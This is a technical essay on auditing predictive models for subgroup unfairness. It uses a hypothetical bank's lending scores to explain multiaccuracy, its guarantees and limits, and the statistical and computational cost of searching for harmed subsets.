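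Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, describe a lender that requires a 0.7 chance of repayment. Its scores for group A are all 0 or 1 and always right, while everyone in group B gets 0.5. The lender approves every qualified member of A and nobody from B, although half of B is qualified. Ordering it to approve more people from B doesn't fix this, because it can't tell which of them are qualified, and half of those it picks will default.

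More information would fix this, and Garg and colleagues formalize the idea as a *refinement*. A calibrated predictor refines a coarser one if its scores average v among the people the coarser one scores v. Splitting R into 100 people with 0.9 and 100 with 0.1 is a refinement because the average is still 0.5. They prove that if a lender approves the same number of people as before, refined scores never lower the share of repayers who get loans and never raise the share of defaulters who do. Version B fixes the threshold instead of the number of approvals, so the bank would approve 100 more people. If 90 of them repay, S's figures match everyone else's, and the bank gains the equivalent of 75 good loans after subtracting the losses from the ten defaults.

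This works only if the information exists. Garg and colleagues give two reasons why one group's scores might bunch in the middle: its members may really be less predictable, or somebody may have lost information about them while producing the scores. They think it can be hard or even impossible to tell which reason applies, but the difference affects whether anyone is to blame. If R's residents have incomes and credit histories that the bank ignored, then "residents of R with a good credit history" is a subset that the bank underrates, and an audit can find it by testing the ignored facts. If nothing known about R's residents separates repayers from defaulters, 0.5 is the best prediction anyone can make for them.

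### Coarse scores and missing features

Version B involves no false statement about anyone, so it is convenient for a lender that wants to discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a hypothetical bank that wants to avoid black applicants. Black and white applicants from the same zip code default equally often, but black applicants tend to live in zip codes where defaults are common. The bank scores everyone by zip code alone and ignores income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated for both races, and it can use them to justify refusing nearly every black applicant, including those it would have approved had it looked at their files. The paper compares this to redlining and notes that the bank loses money by turning away good customers.

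As with ordinary redlining, the approval rates would reveal this bank's discrimination. The bank could argue that its scores are accurate, and calibration appears to support that defence. In version B, the bank uses coarse scoring for only a tenth of S, so even the approval rates are close between groups.

Coarse scoring can help or hurt a group, depending on which side of the threshold the group's average falls. With a threshold of 0.4, the bank in version B would lend to everyone in R, including those who would default. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a court system could favour white defendants in this way. If the average white defendant is low-risk, scoring all white defendants near that average would keep every one of them out of jail before trial, including any who are dangerous.

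Coarse categories such as "low" and "high" risk can also hide discrimination. An agency can set a lower cut-off between them for one group than for another, choosing both so that each category has the same average outcome in both groups. The categories are then calibrated, but some members of the first group stay in jail while members of the other group with exactly the same risk go free.

Throwing away information can make a predictor look fairer. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending for the Florida defendants in the COMPAS data and supposed that courts would detain anyone above 25%. The false positive rate was much higher for black defendants than for white ones, although the scores ranked defendants by risk equally well in both groups. They then merged larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk black defendants and gave everyone in a set its average score.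 The false positive rate for black defendants fell until it matched the rate for white defendants. By then, the black defendants above the threshold were no longer the riskiest ones. The chance that a black defendant who reoffended had a higher score than one who didn't had fallen from 76% to 57%, and random scores would give 50%.

Some fairness methods deliberately worsen predictions for part of a group to pass a group-level check. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) sought to equalize one error rate between two groups while keeping the scores calibrated. When nobody can improve the predictions for the worse-served group, the best solution is to make them worse for the other group. For each person in that other group, the method has a fixed probability of replacing their score with the group's average. Pleiss and colleagues found this result unsettling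 and expected most practitioners to object to withholding predictions at random, especially in medicine or criminal justice.

Version B uses that method with a probability of 10%, but selects people by address instead of by coin flip. A tenth of S gets S's average score of 0.5, and all the group-level figures match what they would be, on average, if the bank had chosen those 200 people at random. Comparing S with everyone else therefore can't show whether the bank chose them at random or singled out one district.

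Designers also simplify models for good reasons, such as making them easier to explain or cheaper to run. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) examines how this affects a disadvantaged group, defined as one with fewer highly qualified members, when group membership itself doesn't affect qualifications. A simplified model lumps together everyone who shares a few chosen features and gives them all their average score. The paper proves that for any such model, there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both accuracy and the disadvantaged group's share of places at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rates. The proof finds a lump that contains either disadvantaged applicants who are better than its average or advantaged ones who are worse, and splits them off. R's creditworthy residents are a minority of the first kind.

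Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Disadvantaged students who write excellent essays lose the chance to show their skill. If disadvantaged students write fewer strong essays on average, because their schools had less money, the college also has a new reason to mark them down for their background, which is now a rough guide to the unread essay. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that forbid employers to ask job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers used race as a substitute for the missing answer.

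Leaving out a protected attribute can have the same effect. In the Florida data, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A court that used the score without regard to sex would detain some women who were less dangerous than men it released. This is an argument against the common assumption that a model can't discriminate on a trait it doesn't use.

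### Malice, neglect and thin data

Versions A and B suggest different things about the bank. A model with no information about R's residents gets about half of them wrong. A model that gets all of them wrong must contain enough information to get all of them right, because swapping the two scores would correct every error. An auditor who finds something like version A has good reason to suspect design. One possible cause is tampering with the training data. Jagielski and Severi (2020) showed in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that this can make a model err on a chosen subpopulation.

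An innocent explanation is still possible when a feature predicts the opposite in R of what it predicts elsewhere. Suppose frequent changes of employer are usually a bad sign, but R is a harbour district where the steadiest earners move from ship to ship. A model trained mostly on other people would rank R's residents backwards. It could easily do worse than chance on them, though it probably wouldn't get every one wrong.

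Version B can arise without such a coincidence. Corbett-Davies and Goel remark that the effects of their zip-code bank can come from "inexperience rather than malice", when designers leave important predictors out of a model. Standard training methods can also produce these effects. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions about their features, and designers usually stop it from splitting a branch that holds too few people, because small branches tend to fit noise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan count this as simplification like any other. If R is too small to split, a designer who follows this good practice will give all 200 residents the branch's average.

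There is evidence of something like version B in American lending. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit reports of 50 million people, linked to their mortgage records. They estimated how risky rejected applicants were from whether those applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. On a standard measure, a widely used credit score was 7–9% worse at separating future defaulters from repayers among minority and low-income mortgage applicants than among others. Scores can be noisy in this way without being too low on average, so comparing a group's average score with its repayment rate might not reveal the problem.

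Blattner and Nelson found that training a separate model for each group made little difference, as did giving minority borrowers more weight, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of features. Differences in the contents of credit files, such as having few loans, a short history or past defaults, mattered much more and explained about half of the gap in predictive power. In a simulated mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. They also describe how the problem sustains itself, because people who can't get credit don't build up a credit history that the next lender could use to assess them.

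The bank's intentions and modelling skill may therefore make no difference to R. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. If a lender made few loans to members of S in the past, or recorded too little about them, it may be unable to learn which of them are creditworthy. Better data would help, but an audit of the existing model can't supply it.

Neglect can also go unnoticed because nobody has thought to name the affected subset. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on about 22,000 images. It was right for 88% of men and 87% of women. An algorithm then sorted the images into 15 clusters, using the model's predictions and the images' visual features. Accuracy in these clusters ranged from 61% to 92%, compared with 80% to 94%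 in the groups that the hospital's records defined. In one cluster, made up mainly of men with a high body mass index, accuracy was 89%, slightly better than average. But the model caught only about 10% of the enlarged hearts there, compared with 47% overall. Most people in that cluster had normal hearts, so the model could miss nearly all the enlarged ones and still have high accuracy.

The clusters probably exaggerate the contrast, because the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form them. It tended to group patients with low scores, and the model will miss most of the enlarged hearts in such a cluster. Even so, the records couldn't explain all the differences. The dataset has more than 80 kinds of annotation, yet two clusters with similar descriptions differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts the model detected.

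## Multiaccuracy: the guarantee and what it rules out

Multiaccuracy requires a predictor's scores to be right on average within every subset in a large collection, rather than within a few named groups.

### The definition

Kim and colleagues start from a class C of *tests*. A test is a function c that gives each person x a number between −1 and 1. A predictor f is multiaccurate for C, with tolerance α, if

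E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α, for every c in C

E is the average over the whole population the auditor samples from. The simplest kind of test gives 1 to everyone in a subset T and 0 to everyone else. Its value is the sum of the residuals in T divided by the size of the whole population, so it is large when the bank overrates many people in T. The inequality does not limit negative values, so to detect underrating, the class also needs the reversed test, which gives −1 to everyone in T. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) avoids needing both tests by taking the absolute value of the average.

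Other tests use the numbers in between, such as one that rises steadily from −1 for the youngest applicant to 1 for the oldest. This test has a large value if the bank tends to overrate older people and underrate younger ones, even if no single age group stands out. A test can also use facts that the predictor doesn't take as inputs, which may include a person's race.

The definition refers only to scores, labels and tests, so it applies unchanged even if an adversary chose the predictor, which Kim and colleagues explicitly allow.

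### Where the idea came from

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had introduced the same idea as *accuracy in expectation*. In their version, a predictor is accurate in expectation on a subset T if

|E[f(x) − p\*(x) | x in T]| ≤ α

where p\*(x) is the true probability that x repays. Kim and colleagues replaced this probability, which nobody can observe, with the label. That makes little difference in a large subset, where the average label is close to the average probability. They also took the average over the whole population instead of within T, which makes a big difference to small subsets.

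Hébert-Johnson and colleagues treated accuracy in expectation as a first step toward multicalibration, which also requires calibration on every subset. They credit the algorithm for achieving accuracy in expectation to Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, who published it in 2009 while working on pseudorandomness, the study of things that look random to an observer with limited computing power. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) note in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that multiaccuracy is equivalent to *computational indistinguishability*, a concept from that field.

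To show the equivalence, we replace each person's real label with a simulated one that is 1 with probability f(x) and 0 otherwise. The average of c(x) times the label is E[c(x)·f(x)] with simulated labels and E[c(x)·y(x)] with real ones, and the difference is the value of the test. So if the bank's predictor is multiaccurate, no test in C can distinguish, by more than α, the real world from one in which the bank's scores are the true probabilities.

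A bank may still need to check its model for multiaccuracy even if the model predicts as well as any rival. Casacuberta and colleagues study *omnipredictors*, whose scores let a user do about as well as the best rule in some benchmark class, for every way of weighting mistakes in a given family. They prove that an omnipredictor's average score can still differ from the average label by 0.25 or more. This happens when the benchmark rules predict the labels so poorly that a biased predictor can match their performance.

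### The guarantee for a subset of a given size

Suppose that T has mass γ and that C contains both the test for T and its reverse. The value of the test is γ times the average residual within T, and multiaccuracy keeps it between −α and α. Dividing by γ gives the basic protection:

|E[f(x) − y(x) | x in T]| ≤ α/γ

Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, derives the same bound and explains why it has to be weaker for small subsets. Few people in the auditor's sample will belong to them, so a uniform guarantee would take far more data. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, use a tolerance of α/√γ within each subset, which grows at the same rate as sampling error. With α = 0.01, the three versions allow the following average bias in the example bank's groups:

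| Subset | Mass | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | Balakrishnan and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.05 |
| R | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.5 |
| Repayers in R | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

No average residual can be larger than 1, so the last entry in the bottom row is no protection at all.

In Version A, the bank gets everyone in R wrong. An auditor can't use "repayers in R" as a test, because repayment is an outcome. But suppose the people in R who will repay are exactly those with a long credit history. The test "residents of R with a long credit history" then picks out the same 100 people. They all score 0.1 and all repay, so their average residual is −0.9 and the test has a value of 0.01 × −0.9 = −0.009. The bank passes if the tolerance is 0.01 but fails if it is 0.005.

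A bank that passes at a tolerance of 0.005 can still refuse all 100 of them. If it raises their scores from 0.1 to 0.5, the value becomes exactly −0.005, which passes, but 0.5 is still below version B's cut-off of 0.6. To force their average score above 0.6, the auditor needs a tolerance below 0.004, which requires more data. For this one test, the auditor needs about 2,000 labelled applicants to separate a value of −0.009 from the limit of −0.005 by two standard errors, and about 10,000 to separate −0.005 from a limit of −0.004.

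Averaging over the whole population does have one advantage, which is that the value for S equals the value for R plus the value for the rest of S. If the bank underrates R and is unbiased on everyone else, the test for S has the same value as the test for R, however large S is. The bank can hide its underrating of R from the test for S only by overrating other members of S by the same total amount. In the disguised redlining described earlier, the value for R is −0.008, and the 100 defaulters who get loans elsewhere in S bring the value for the rest of S to +0.008.

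### Low bias can go with high error

In version A, the test for R as a whole equals zero, although the bank has misclassified everyone in R. Multiaccuracy limits bias, in which large errors in opposite directions cancel.

Balakrishnan and colleagues give the smallest possible example. One person has label 0, another has label 1, and the predictor gives each the other's label. It is wrong about both, yet its average residual is zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which everyone in a group has a one-half chance of the outcome, but the predictor gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The scores are accurate in expectation, but they divide people with the same chance of the outcome into two categories, only one of which will get loans. For this reason, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues considered accuracy in expectation too weak on its own.

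### When multiaccuracy does limit errors

The cancelling stops if a test changes sign along with the label. Kim and colleagues use this to prove a bound on the error rate, which they call Proposition 1. Let ŷ(x) = 1 − 2y(x), which is −1 for a repayer and 1 for a defaulter. Let ŷ_T be the same function within T and 0 outside it. Suppose that T has mass at least γ and that some test c in the class is close to ŷ_T, in the sense that

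E|c(x) − ŷ_T(x)| ≤ τ

If f is multiaccurate with tolerance α, then the share of T that it misclassifies, meaning that it puts their scores on the wrong side of ½, is at most

2(α + τ)/γ

The proof splits the value of c into two parts:

E[c · (f − y)] = E[ŷ_T · (f − y)] + E[(c − ŷ_T) · (f − y)]

In the first part, a defaulter in T contributes 1 × (f(x) − 0) = f(x), and a repayer contributes −1 × (f(x) − 1) = 1 − f(x). Each contribution is the size of that person's residual, so none is negative and they don't cancel. A misclassified person contributes at least ½, so if e is the share of T that f misclassifies, the first part is at least γe/2. The second part is at least −τ, because no residual is larger than 1 in size. Under multiaccuracy, the two parts add up to at most α, so γe/2 − τ ≤ α, which rearranges to the bound.

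For R, γ is 0.02. With α = 0.001 and τ = 0.002, the bound is 2 × 0.003/0.02 = 30%, or 60 of the 200 residents. If a test gives −1 to residents of R with a long credit history, 1 to its other residents, and 0 to everyone outside R, each resident with the wrong sign adds 2/10,000 to τ, so τ = 0.002 means that credit history is misleading for ten residents. The auditor can use this test, which is right about 95% of R, to conclude that the bank's scores are right about at least 70% of R.

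That is a large loss, and it grows quickly as the test makes more errors. If the test has the wrong sign for a share q of T, then τ = 2qγ and the bound becomes 2α/γ + 4q. Once q reaches a quarter, the bound is at least 100%, so a test with the right sign for three-quarters of T guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes a cut-off of ½. With a cut-off of 0.6, a repayer whom the bank refuses may have a residual of only −0.4, and the 30% bound rises to 37.5%.

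The signed test is, however, better at finding harm than the test for long credit histories alone, because it adds the overrated defaulters to the underrated repayers. In version A, its value is 0.018 if credit history separates the two groups perfectly and 0.0162 if it is misleading for ten residents. Either way, the bank fails even with a tolerance of 0.01.

### Choosing the tests

An audit can't include every possible test, because passing them all would mean knowing almost everybody's label in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that when a group does better than its scores predicted, the bank may have been too lazy to notice the group's potential, or the group may just have been lucky. They would hold the bank responsible only for groups that someone could have picked out efficiently from the data at hand.

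Protection improves slowly as tests are added. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) contains a lemma that gives the rate. If the available facts sort people into N equally common types, a suitable family of roughly e^K tests, each assigning 1 or −1 to every type, limits the average gap between a type's score and its true rate to a constant times α√(N/K), where α is the tolerance. Halving this bound at the same tolerance requires quadrupling K, which raises the number of tests to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

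The four-feature subsets that Kim and colleagues suggest, called *conjunctions*, make up a more modest class. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 3.8 million subsets with up to four conditions. With 100 features, there are about 64 million. The data needed to estimate all of their values at once grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, so it rises by less than a fifth. (Searching through them is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

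Some of these subsets, such as black women over 40, are familiar from discrimination law, but most are not. Tenants over 60 who live alone and changed banks last year are also a conjunction of four features, and no statute mentions them. Singling out groups by sensitive traits for special treatment can be illegal, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count it as a side benefit that the auditor doesn't do this.

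A subset that takes five conditions to describe still gets some protection. Since values add up, dropping one condition gives a test in the class with the same value, unless the bank overrates the people this adds. More complicated patterns can escape detection entirely. Suppose that each applicant has ten independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and that the bank underrates everyone with an odd number of yeses and overrates everyone else by the same amount. Any conjunction of four features contains equal numbers of underrated and overrated applicants, so every test has a value of zero. A real bank is very unlikely to produce this pattern by accident, but a malicious one could do so on purpose.

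### Labels that carry past discrimination

Multiaccuracy compares scores with labels, so it can only be as fair as the labels. Suppose that lenders used to charge R's residents higher interest than others, and that as a result only 60 of the 100 who could have repaid on ordinary terms did so. The records correctly show that the other 40 defaulted. A score of 0.3 for everyone in R matches the labels on average and passes the test for R, but it leads lenders to refuse new loans there because of defaults that the old interest rates caused.

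In *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023) note that success rarely depends on the individual alone, but also on the person's past and present environment. They ask whether training data from the real world can be used to predict what would happen in a better one. They work out exactly when this is possible, and the condition depends closely on the existence of uncertainty. But someone must first specify how the better world would differ from the real one, and an auditor can't determine that from loan records.

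Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't address unfair data, and describe this as its most important omission. They aimed only to stop an algorithm from adding discrimination of its own as it learns. They suggest that a lender could first make a predictor accurate on many subsets, then adjust it in favour of a disadvantaged group. That order seems sensible, because if the bank applied a uniform correction to version A's scores, it could raise the average for S while R's repayers stayed far below its other members.

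Labels can also be wrong, for example when a lender records a disputed bill as a default. Blanc proves a limit on the resulting error. Suppose the true labels follow some yes-or-no rule in the class and someone has changed a share η of them. Take a predictor that is multiaccurate on the altered labels, and turn each score into a yes or no by flipping a coin with that probability. The answers will disagree with the true rule for at most a share η + α of the population. Methods that must give a fixed yes or no can do no better than 2η in the worst case. However, η is a share of the whole population. If all the wrong labels are in R, η is only 0.02, and the predictor can stay within this limit and still be wrong about everyone who lives there.

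An auditor who knows how the labels went wrong can do better. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to estimate subgroup residuals from several kinds of incomplete labels. In one of their settings, the auditor has a list of people who repaid and a separate pool of applicants without labels. If a share π of all applicants would repay, the value of a test is

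(average of c · f over the pool) − π × (average of c over the people who repaid)

For residents of R with a long credit history in version A, this is 0.01 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.02 = −0.009, the same as with full labels. In tests on real data, Futami and Ishida found that such estimates can track those from full labels.

The method assumes that the list is a random sample of everyone who would repay, which is doubtful in lending. If lenders used to approve R's residents half as often as other people, the list would contain about half as many of them as it should. The estimate would shrink to about −0.004, and the bank would pass with a tolerance of 0.005. The estimate would show even less of the current discrimination if past discrimination against R had been worse.

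### Features that can't identify the qualified

Even with perfect labels, the auditor may lack the facts needed to tell a group's qualified members from the rest. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the only thing anyone knows about a person is whether they belong to S. The class then contains no smaller group within S to test, so a bank that gives everyone in S the group's average score passes the audit.

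An auditor who has facts that the bank ignored, such as credit histories, can use them in the tests. How much this helps depends on how informative the facts are. Suppose everyone in R scores 0.5, as in version B, and 80 of the 100 residents with a long credit history repay, as do 20 of the other 100. The average residual of those with a long history is −0.3, so the test value is −0.003. The bank passes at a tolerance of 0.005 but fails at 0.002. Proposition 1 is almost useless here, because credit history wrongly predicts repayment for a fifth of R and 4q is already 80%.

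If no available fact separates repayers from defaulters, multiaccuracy requires only that the bank get R's average right. Kim and colleagues accept that an auditor will miss mistakes that look too complicated, whether for lack of data or computing power.

### Who chooses the class

An auditor can't include every test, so somebody has to choose which ones to include and can leave out the subset that matters. Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, analyse how predictions are compared with how often outcomes occur, and identify three choices about how to group people and one about how to combine the groups' errors. Multiaccuracy settles the last choice by judging a predictor on its worst test. It leaves open which facts to use, where to divide age or income into bands, and how many conditions to combine.

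These decisions are less sensitive than choosing a short list of groups. Subsets can overlap, and adding a test can only make the audit stricter. People who disagree about whether tenants or left-handed applicants deserve protection can therefore include both, which requires only slightly more data. Leaving out a feature does much more damage, as it would if an audit of version A omitted addresses.

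The auditor also chooses the population. Kim and colleagues say it should ideally reflect the real population, but could also be "aspirational" and give more weight to people who have faced discrimination in the past. If an auditor counted each resident of R ten times, the 100 repayers there would make up 8.5% of the population instead of 1%. In version A, the value of their test would go from −0.009 to −0.076, and the bank would fail at any of the tolerances used above. But the auditor would have to suspect R already to choose this weighting.

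## How an auditor searches for the harmed subset

An auditor who suspects that a particular district is being harmed can test it directly. Finding a harmed subset that nobody has identified is harder. Kim and colleagues treat this as a learning problem, in which the auditor trains a small model to predict the bank's errors. If the model also predicts errors for people outside its training data, the errors follow a pattern, and the auditor can use that pattern to identify the people the bank is misjudging.

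### Learning to predict the errors

The audit has four steps:

1. Collect applicants who resemble the bank's real ones and whose outcomes the auditor knows.
2. Ask the bank's model for each applicant's score, and subtract the label to get the residual.
3. Train a simple model h to predict the residual from facts about the applicant. Its output h(x) lies between −1 and 1.
4. On a fresh sample, compute the average of h(x) · (f(x) − y(x)). The bank fails if this is above the tolerance α.

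The last step checks the multiaccuracy condition, using the learned h instead of a test written in advance. If h is negative where the bank underrates people and positive where it overrates them, the product of h and the bank's error (prediction minus outcome) is positive in both cases, so the auditor doesn't need a reversed test. Black-box access to the model is enough, as long as it scores the auditor's queries the way it scores real applicants.

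The fresh sample matters because a flexible model can memorise noise. Suppose the bank's only fault were the random 10% error rate it has outside S in version A. A model that memorised every residual in its training sample would reach a value of 0.09 on that sample, ten times the size of the value for R's repayers, but its value on new people would be about zero.

The simplest learner tries every test on a list and keeps the best one. Kim and colleagues used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and shallow decision trees. In one experiment, they audited a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using data on 3,017 people and a tree at most five questions deep. The tree had no access to race or sex, but it could still find errors that fell mostly on one race or sex, because features such as occupation carry some of the same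 information.

The auditor can also use the learned h to understand the model's errors, by looking at the cases where h predicts the largest ones. Kim and colleagues did this for a model that classified photographs of faces by sex. The three photographs with the largest predicted errors were all of women, and those with the smallest were of men in suits.

The features an auditor uses affect what it can find. In the same experiment, Kim and colleagues compared a general-purpose encoding of the photographs with features from the audited network's inner layers. After corrections based on the audit, the error rate for dark-skinned women was 12.5% with the general encoding and 17.0% with features from one of the inner layers. A network trained only to predict sex may have lost information about skin colour that the auditor needs.

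### A decision tree on version A

In version A, the bank gives the wrong score to all 200 residents of R. A decision tree would sort applicants by yes-or-no questions and predict the average residual in each final branch. The usual algorithm builds the tree one question at a time, choosing the question that most reduces the squared error of the predictions.

On the full population, that algorithm cannot find a useful first question. The average residual is zero inside R and outside it, and also zero among people who score 0.9 and among people who score 0.1. Neither address nor score helps on its own, so the tree may start with an irrelevant feature that happens to look useful in the sample.

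Kim and colleagues run the learner three times, on everyone, on people with scores up to ½, and on people with scores above ½, and keep the strongest result. One of their reasons is that a model may have different causes for its false positives and its false negatives. The split also solves the problem in version A. The low scorers are:

| Applicants who score 0.1 | Number | Number who repay | Average residual |
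|---|---|---|---|
| Outside S | 4,000 | 400 | 0 |
| In S but outside R | 900 | 0 | +0.1 |
| In R | 100 | 100 | −0.9 |

Splitting on membership in S doesn't reduce the squared error here, because the average residual is zero for S as a whole. Splitting on whether a person lives in R reduces it by 18%, so the tree makes that split first. It then predicts −0.9 for the low scorers in R and about +0.02 for the rest.

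With 3,000 people in the training sample, about 30 would be low scorers from R. On another 3,000 people, the value would be about 0.0083, give or take 0.0015, so the bank fails at a tolerance of 0.005.

So the tree needs only the address and the bank's score. It doesn't need credit histories, because in version A the bank's scores already separate R's repayers from its defaulters, but the wrong way round. It also doesn't need data on who belongs to S. If the address only places people in a region five times the size of R, and the region's other residents are like people outside S, a test for low scorers in that region has the same value as one for low scorers in R. It is somewhat noisier because it includes about 400 people whose errors are random.

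In version B, everyone in R scores 0.5, so address and score can't separate the harmed subset from the rest of R, and the auditor needs credit histories. Even with them, a decision tree that chooses each split by its immediate benefit may not split on district first, because R's average residual is still zero.

A two-question tree can describe the subset "low scorers in R", but the tree-building algorithm might never try it when searching the full population. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) distinguishes the class that an auditor explores from the class on which the guarantee holds, and notes that earlier work often assumed they were the same. When a bank passes a tree-based audit, the algorithm has failed to find a harmed subset. The result extends to every tree of that size only if the algorithm reliably finds a good tree whenever one exists.

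### How many labelled cases the search takes

Take the single test for residents of R with a long credit history, who are exactly R's 100 repayers. Its value is −0.009. Across applicants, the quantity being averaged is −0.9 for one person in a hundred and zero for everyone else, so its standard deviation is about 0.09. For the value to be three standard errors from zero, the auditor needs

n = (3 × 0.09 / 0.009)² = 900

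labelled applicants, of whom about nine would come from the subset.

Nine people are enough for the auditor to be confident that their scores of 0.1 are wrong, because if the scores were right, the chance of all nine repaying would be one in a billion. The auditor still can't tell from nine people how many others like them there are, and the value of the test depends on that too. About one sample in fifty would contain three or fewer such people.

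Searching through many tests takes more data, because the auditor has to guard against the kind of false alarm at issue in *Karlo*. For a single test on an unbiased model, the chance of landing three standard errors from zero is about 0.3%. Now suppose the auditor has 30 yes-or-no features and tries every subset that up to four of them can describe. That makes about 473,000 tests, and well over a thousand would cross the line by luck. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 0.3%, the auditor has to raise the bar to about 5.8 standard errors:

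| Search | Tests | Standard errors required | Labelled cases | From the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named test | 1 | 3 | 900 | 9 |
| Up to four of 30 features | 473,000 | 5.8 | 3,400 | 34 |
| Up to four of 60 features | 8.1 million | 6.3 | 3,900 | 39 |
| Any number of 30 features | 206 trillion | 8.5 | 7,200 | 72 |

The number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, so 206 trillion tests need only eight times as much data as one. These figures are rough because they assume sampling error follows a bell curve. They also give only an even chance of detection, since a subset whose expected value is exactly at the bar will fall short of it half the time. Setting the expected value two standard errors above the bar makes detection nearly certain and raises the figure in the second row to about 6,000.

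Kim and colleagues state the general rule. To estimate every test in a class C to within α, with a chance δ of failure, the auditor needs a sample of the order of

(log |C| + log (1/δ)) / α²

A standard version of this bound requires about 1.3 million people for the 473,000 tests, with a tolerance of 0.005 and a 5% chance of failure. This number is much larger than the table's figures because the bound also covers tests that give everyone −1 or 1, which are far noisier than a test that is zero for 99% of applicants. Kim and colleagues say they did not try to find the best bound.

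### When the sample doesn't match the applicants

All of this assumes a random sample of the people the bank scores. The bank's own loan records are the most convenient source of labels, but they are far from random. In version A, the bank lends only to people who score 0.9, so the records contain R's 100 defaulters and none of its 100 repayers. Every resident of R in the records has a residual of +0.9. An auditor who relied on them would conclude that the bank is too generous to R.

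A sample can also include the right people in the wrong proportions. As with an incomplete list of repayers, a shortage of R's residents shrinks their test value and may let the bank pass. Collecting more data the same way only makes the auditor more certain of the wrong number. An auditor who knows about the shortage can give R's residents extra weight, though this makes the estimate noisier. No weighting helps if the sample contains nobody from the subset.

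Kim and colleagues argue that a small enough tolerance may still help people who are scarce in the sample, and their experiments with an unbalanced set of photographs gave this some support. That seems right when the few members of a group in the sample are typical of it. A small tolerance doesn't help with loan records, where the bank's own decisions determine who is missing.

### Why the search can be hard

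As the number of tests grows, computing time becomes a problem long before the amount of data does. Checking 473,000 tests on 3,400 people takes about 1.6 billion steps, or under two seconds at a billion steps per second. At the same speed, checking 206 trillion tests on 7,200 people, one at a time, would take about 47 years. With 60 features instead of 30, trying every combination is infeasible.

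An algorithm might be able to find a harmed subset without checking every candidate. Kearns and colleagues showed that finding one is exactly as hard as a problem called *weak agnostic learning*. In that problem, a learner gets examples with noisy labels and a class of yes-or-no functions. The learner is "agnostic" because it assumes nothing about where the labels come from. If some function in the class predicts the labels correctly with probability ½ + ε, the learner has to find one that is correct with probability ½ + ε′, where ε′ is positive but may be smaller than ε. Its running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε′.

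Their result for statistical parity concerns banks that approve half of all applicants. They measure unfairness to a group as u, its mass times the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. The two directions of the proof work like this:

The auditor treats the bank's decisions as labels and asks the learner to predict them from protected attributes. If a group has unfairness u, predicting "approved" for its members and "refused" for everyone else (or the reverse) is right with probability ½ + 2u. In the gerrymandering example, black men are a quarter of the population. The bank approves all of them but only half of the whole population, so u is ⅛, and predicting that the bank approves only black men is right 75% of the time. The learner will therefore find a function that predicts better than chance, and that function identifies a group that the bank treats unusually.

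*From auditing to learning.* Someone who wants to predict a set of labels can treat them as a bank's decisions and give them to an auditor. If any function in the class predicts the labels well, the group it defines has an unusual "approval" rate, so the auditor has to report an unfair group. The auditor may report a different group with a smaller gap, but guessing one label inside that group and the other outside it still beats chance.

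The same argument, applied only to people whose label is 0, proves the result for false positive rates. In both cases, the proof preserves the data, so a learner that works on one population yields an auditor for that same population.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a matching result for building a multicalibrated predictor. If the current predictor is miscalibrated on some subset in the class, they construct labels that correlate with membership of that subset. A weak agnostic learner then finds a function that correlates with those labels. This function may not correspond to any subset in the class, but it is enough to improve the predictor.

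For the other direction, suppose an algorithm can build a multicalibrated predictor for any set of labels. If a function c in the class correlates with the labels, the predictor's scores must also correlate with c, because they match the labels on average when weighted by c. This means the scores vary. Because the predictor is calibrated, varying scores correlate with the labels, so the predictor solves the learning problem, though its correlation with the labels may be weaker than c's. If labels and scores both run from −1 to 1, a correlation of 0.2 between c and the labels guarantees a correlation of only about 0.04 between the predictor and the labels.

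Computer scientists consider agnostic learning very hard in general. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, no auditing algorithm runs in polynomial time on every population, even for groups as simple as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues derive a similar limit from cryptography. For some classes of subsets, the running time must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of subsets. An auditor therefore can't search these classes in time proportional to the logarithm of that number, even though an amount of data proportional to the logarithm is enough.

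### Subsets that no efficient auditor can find

These results mean that there are subsets no efficient auditor can find. If the rule for belonging to a subset looks random to every efficient algorithm, the errors on that subset look like noise. An efficient auditor that found a test correlated with those errors would have distinguished the rule from randomness, contradicting the assumption.

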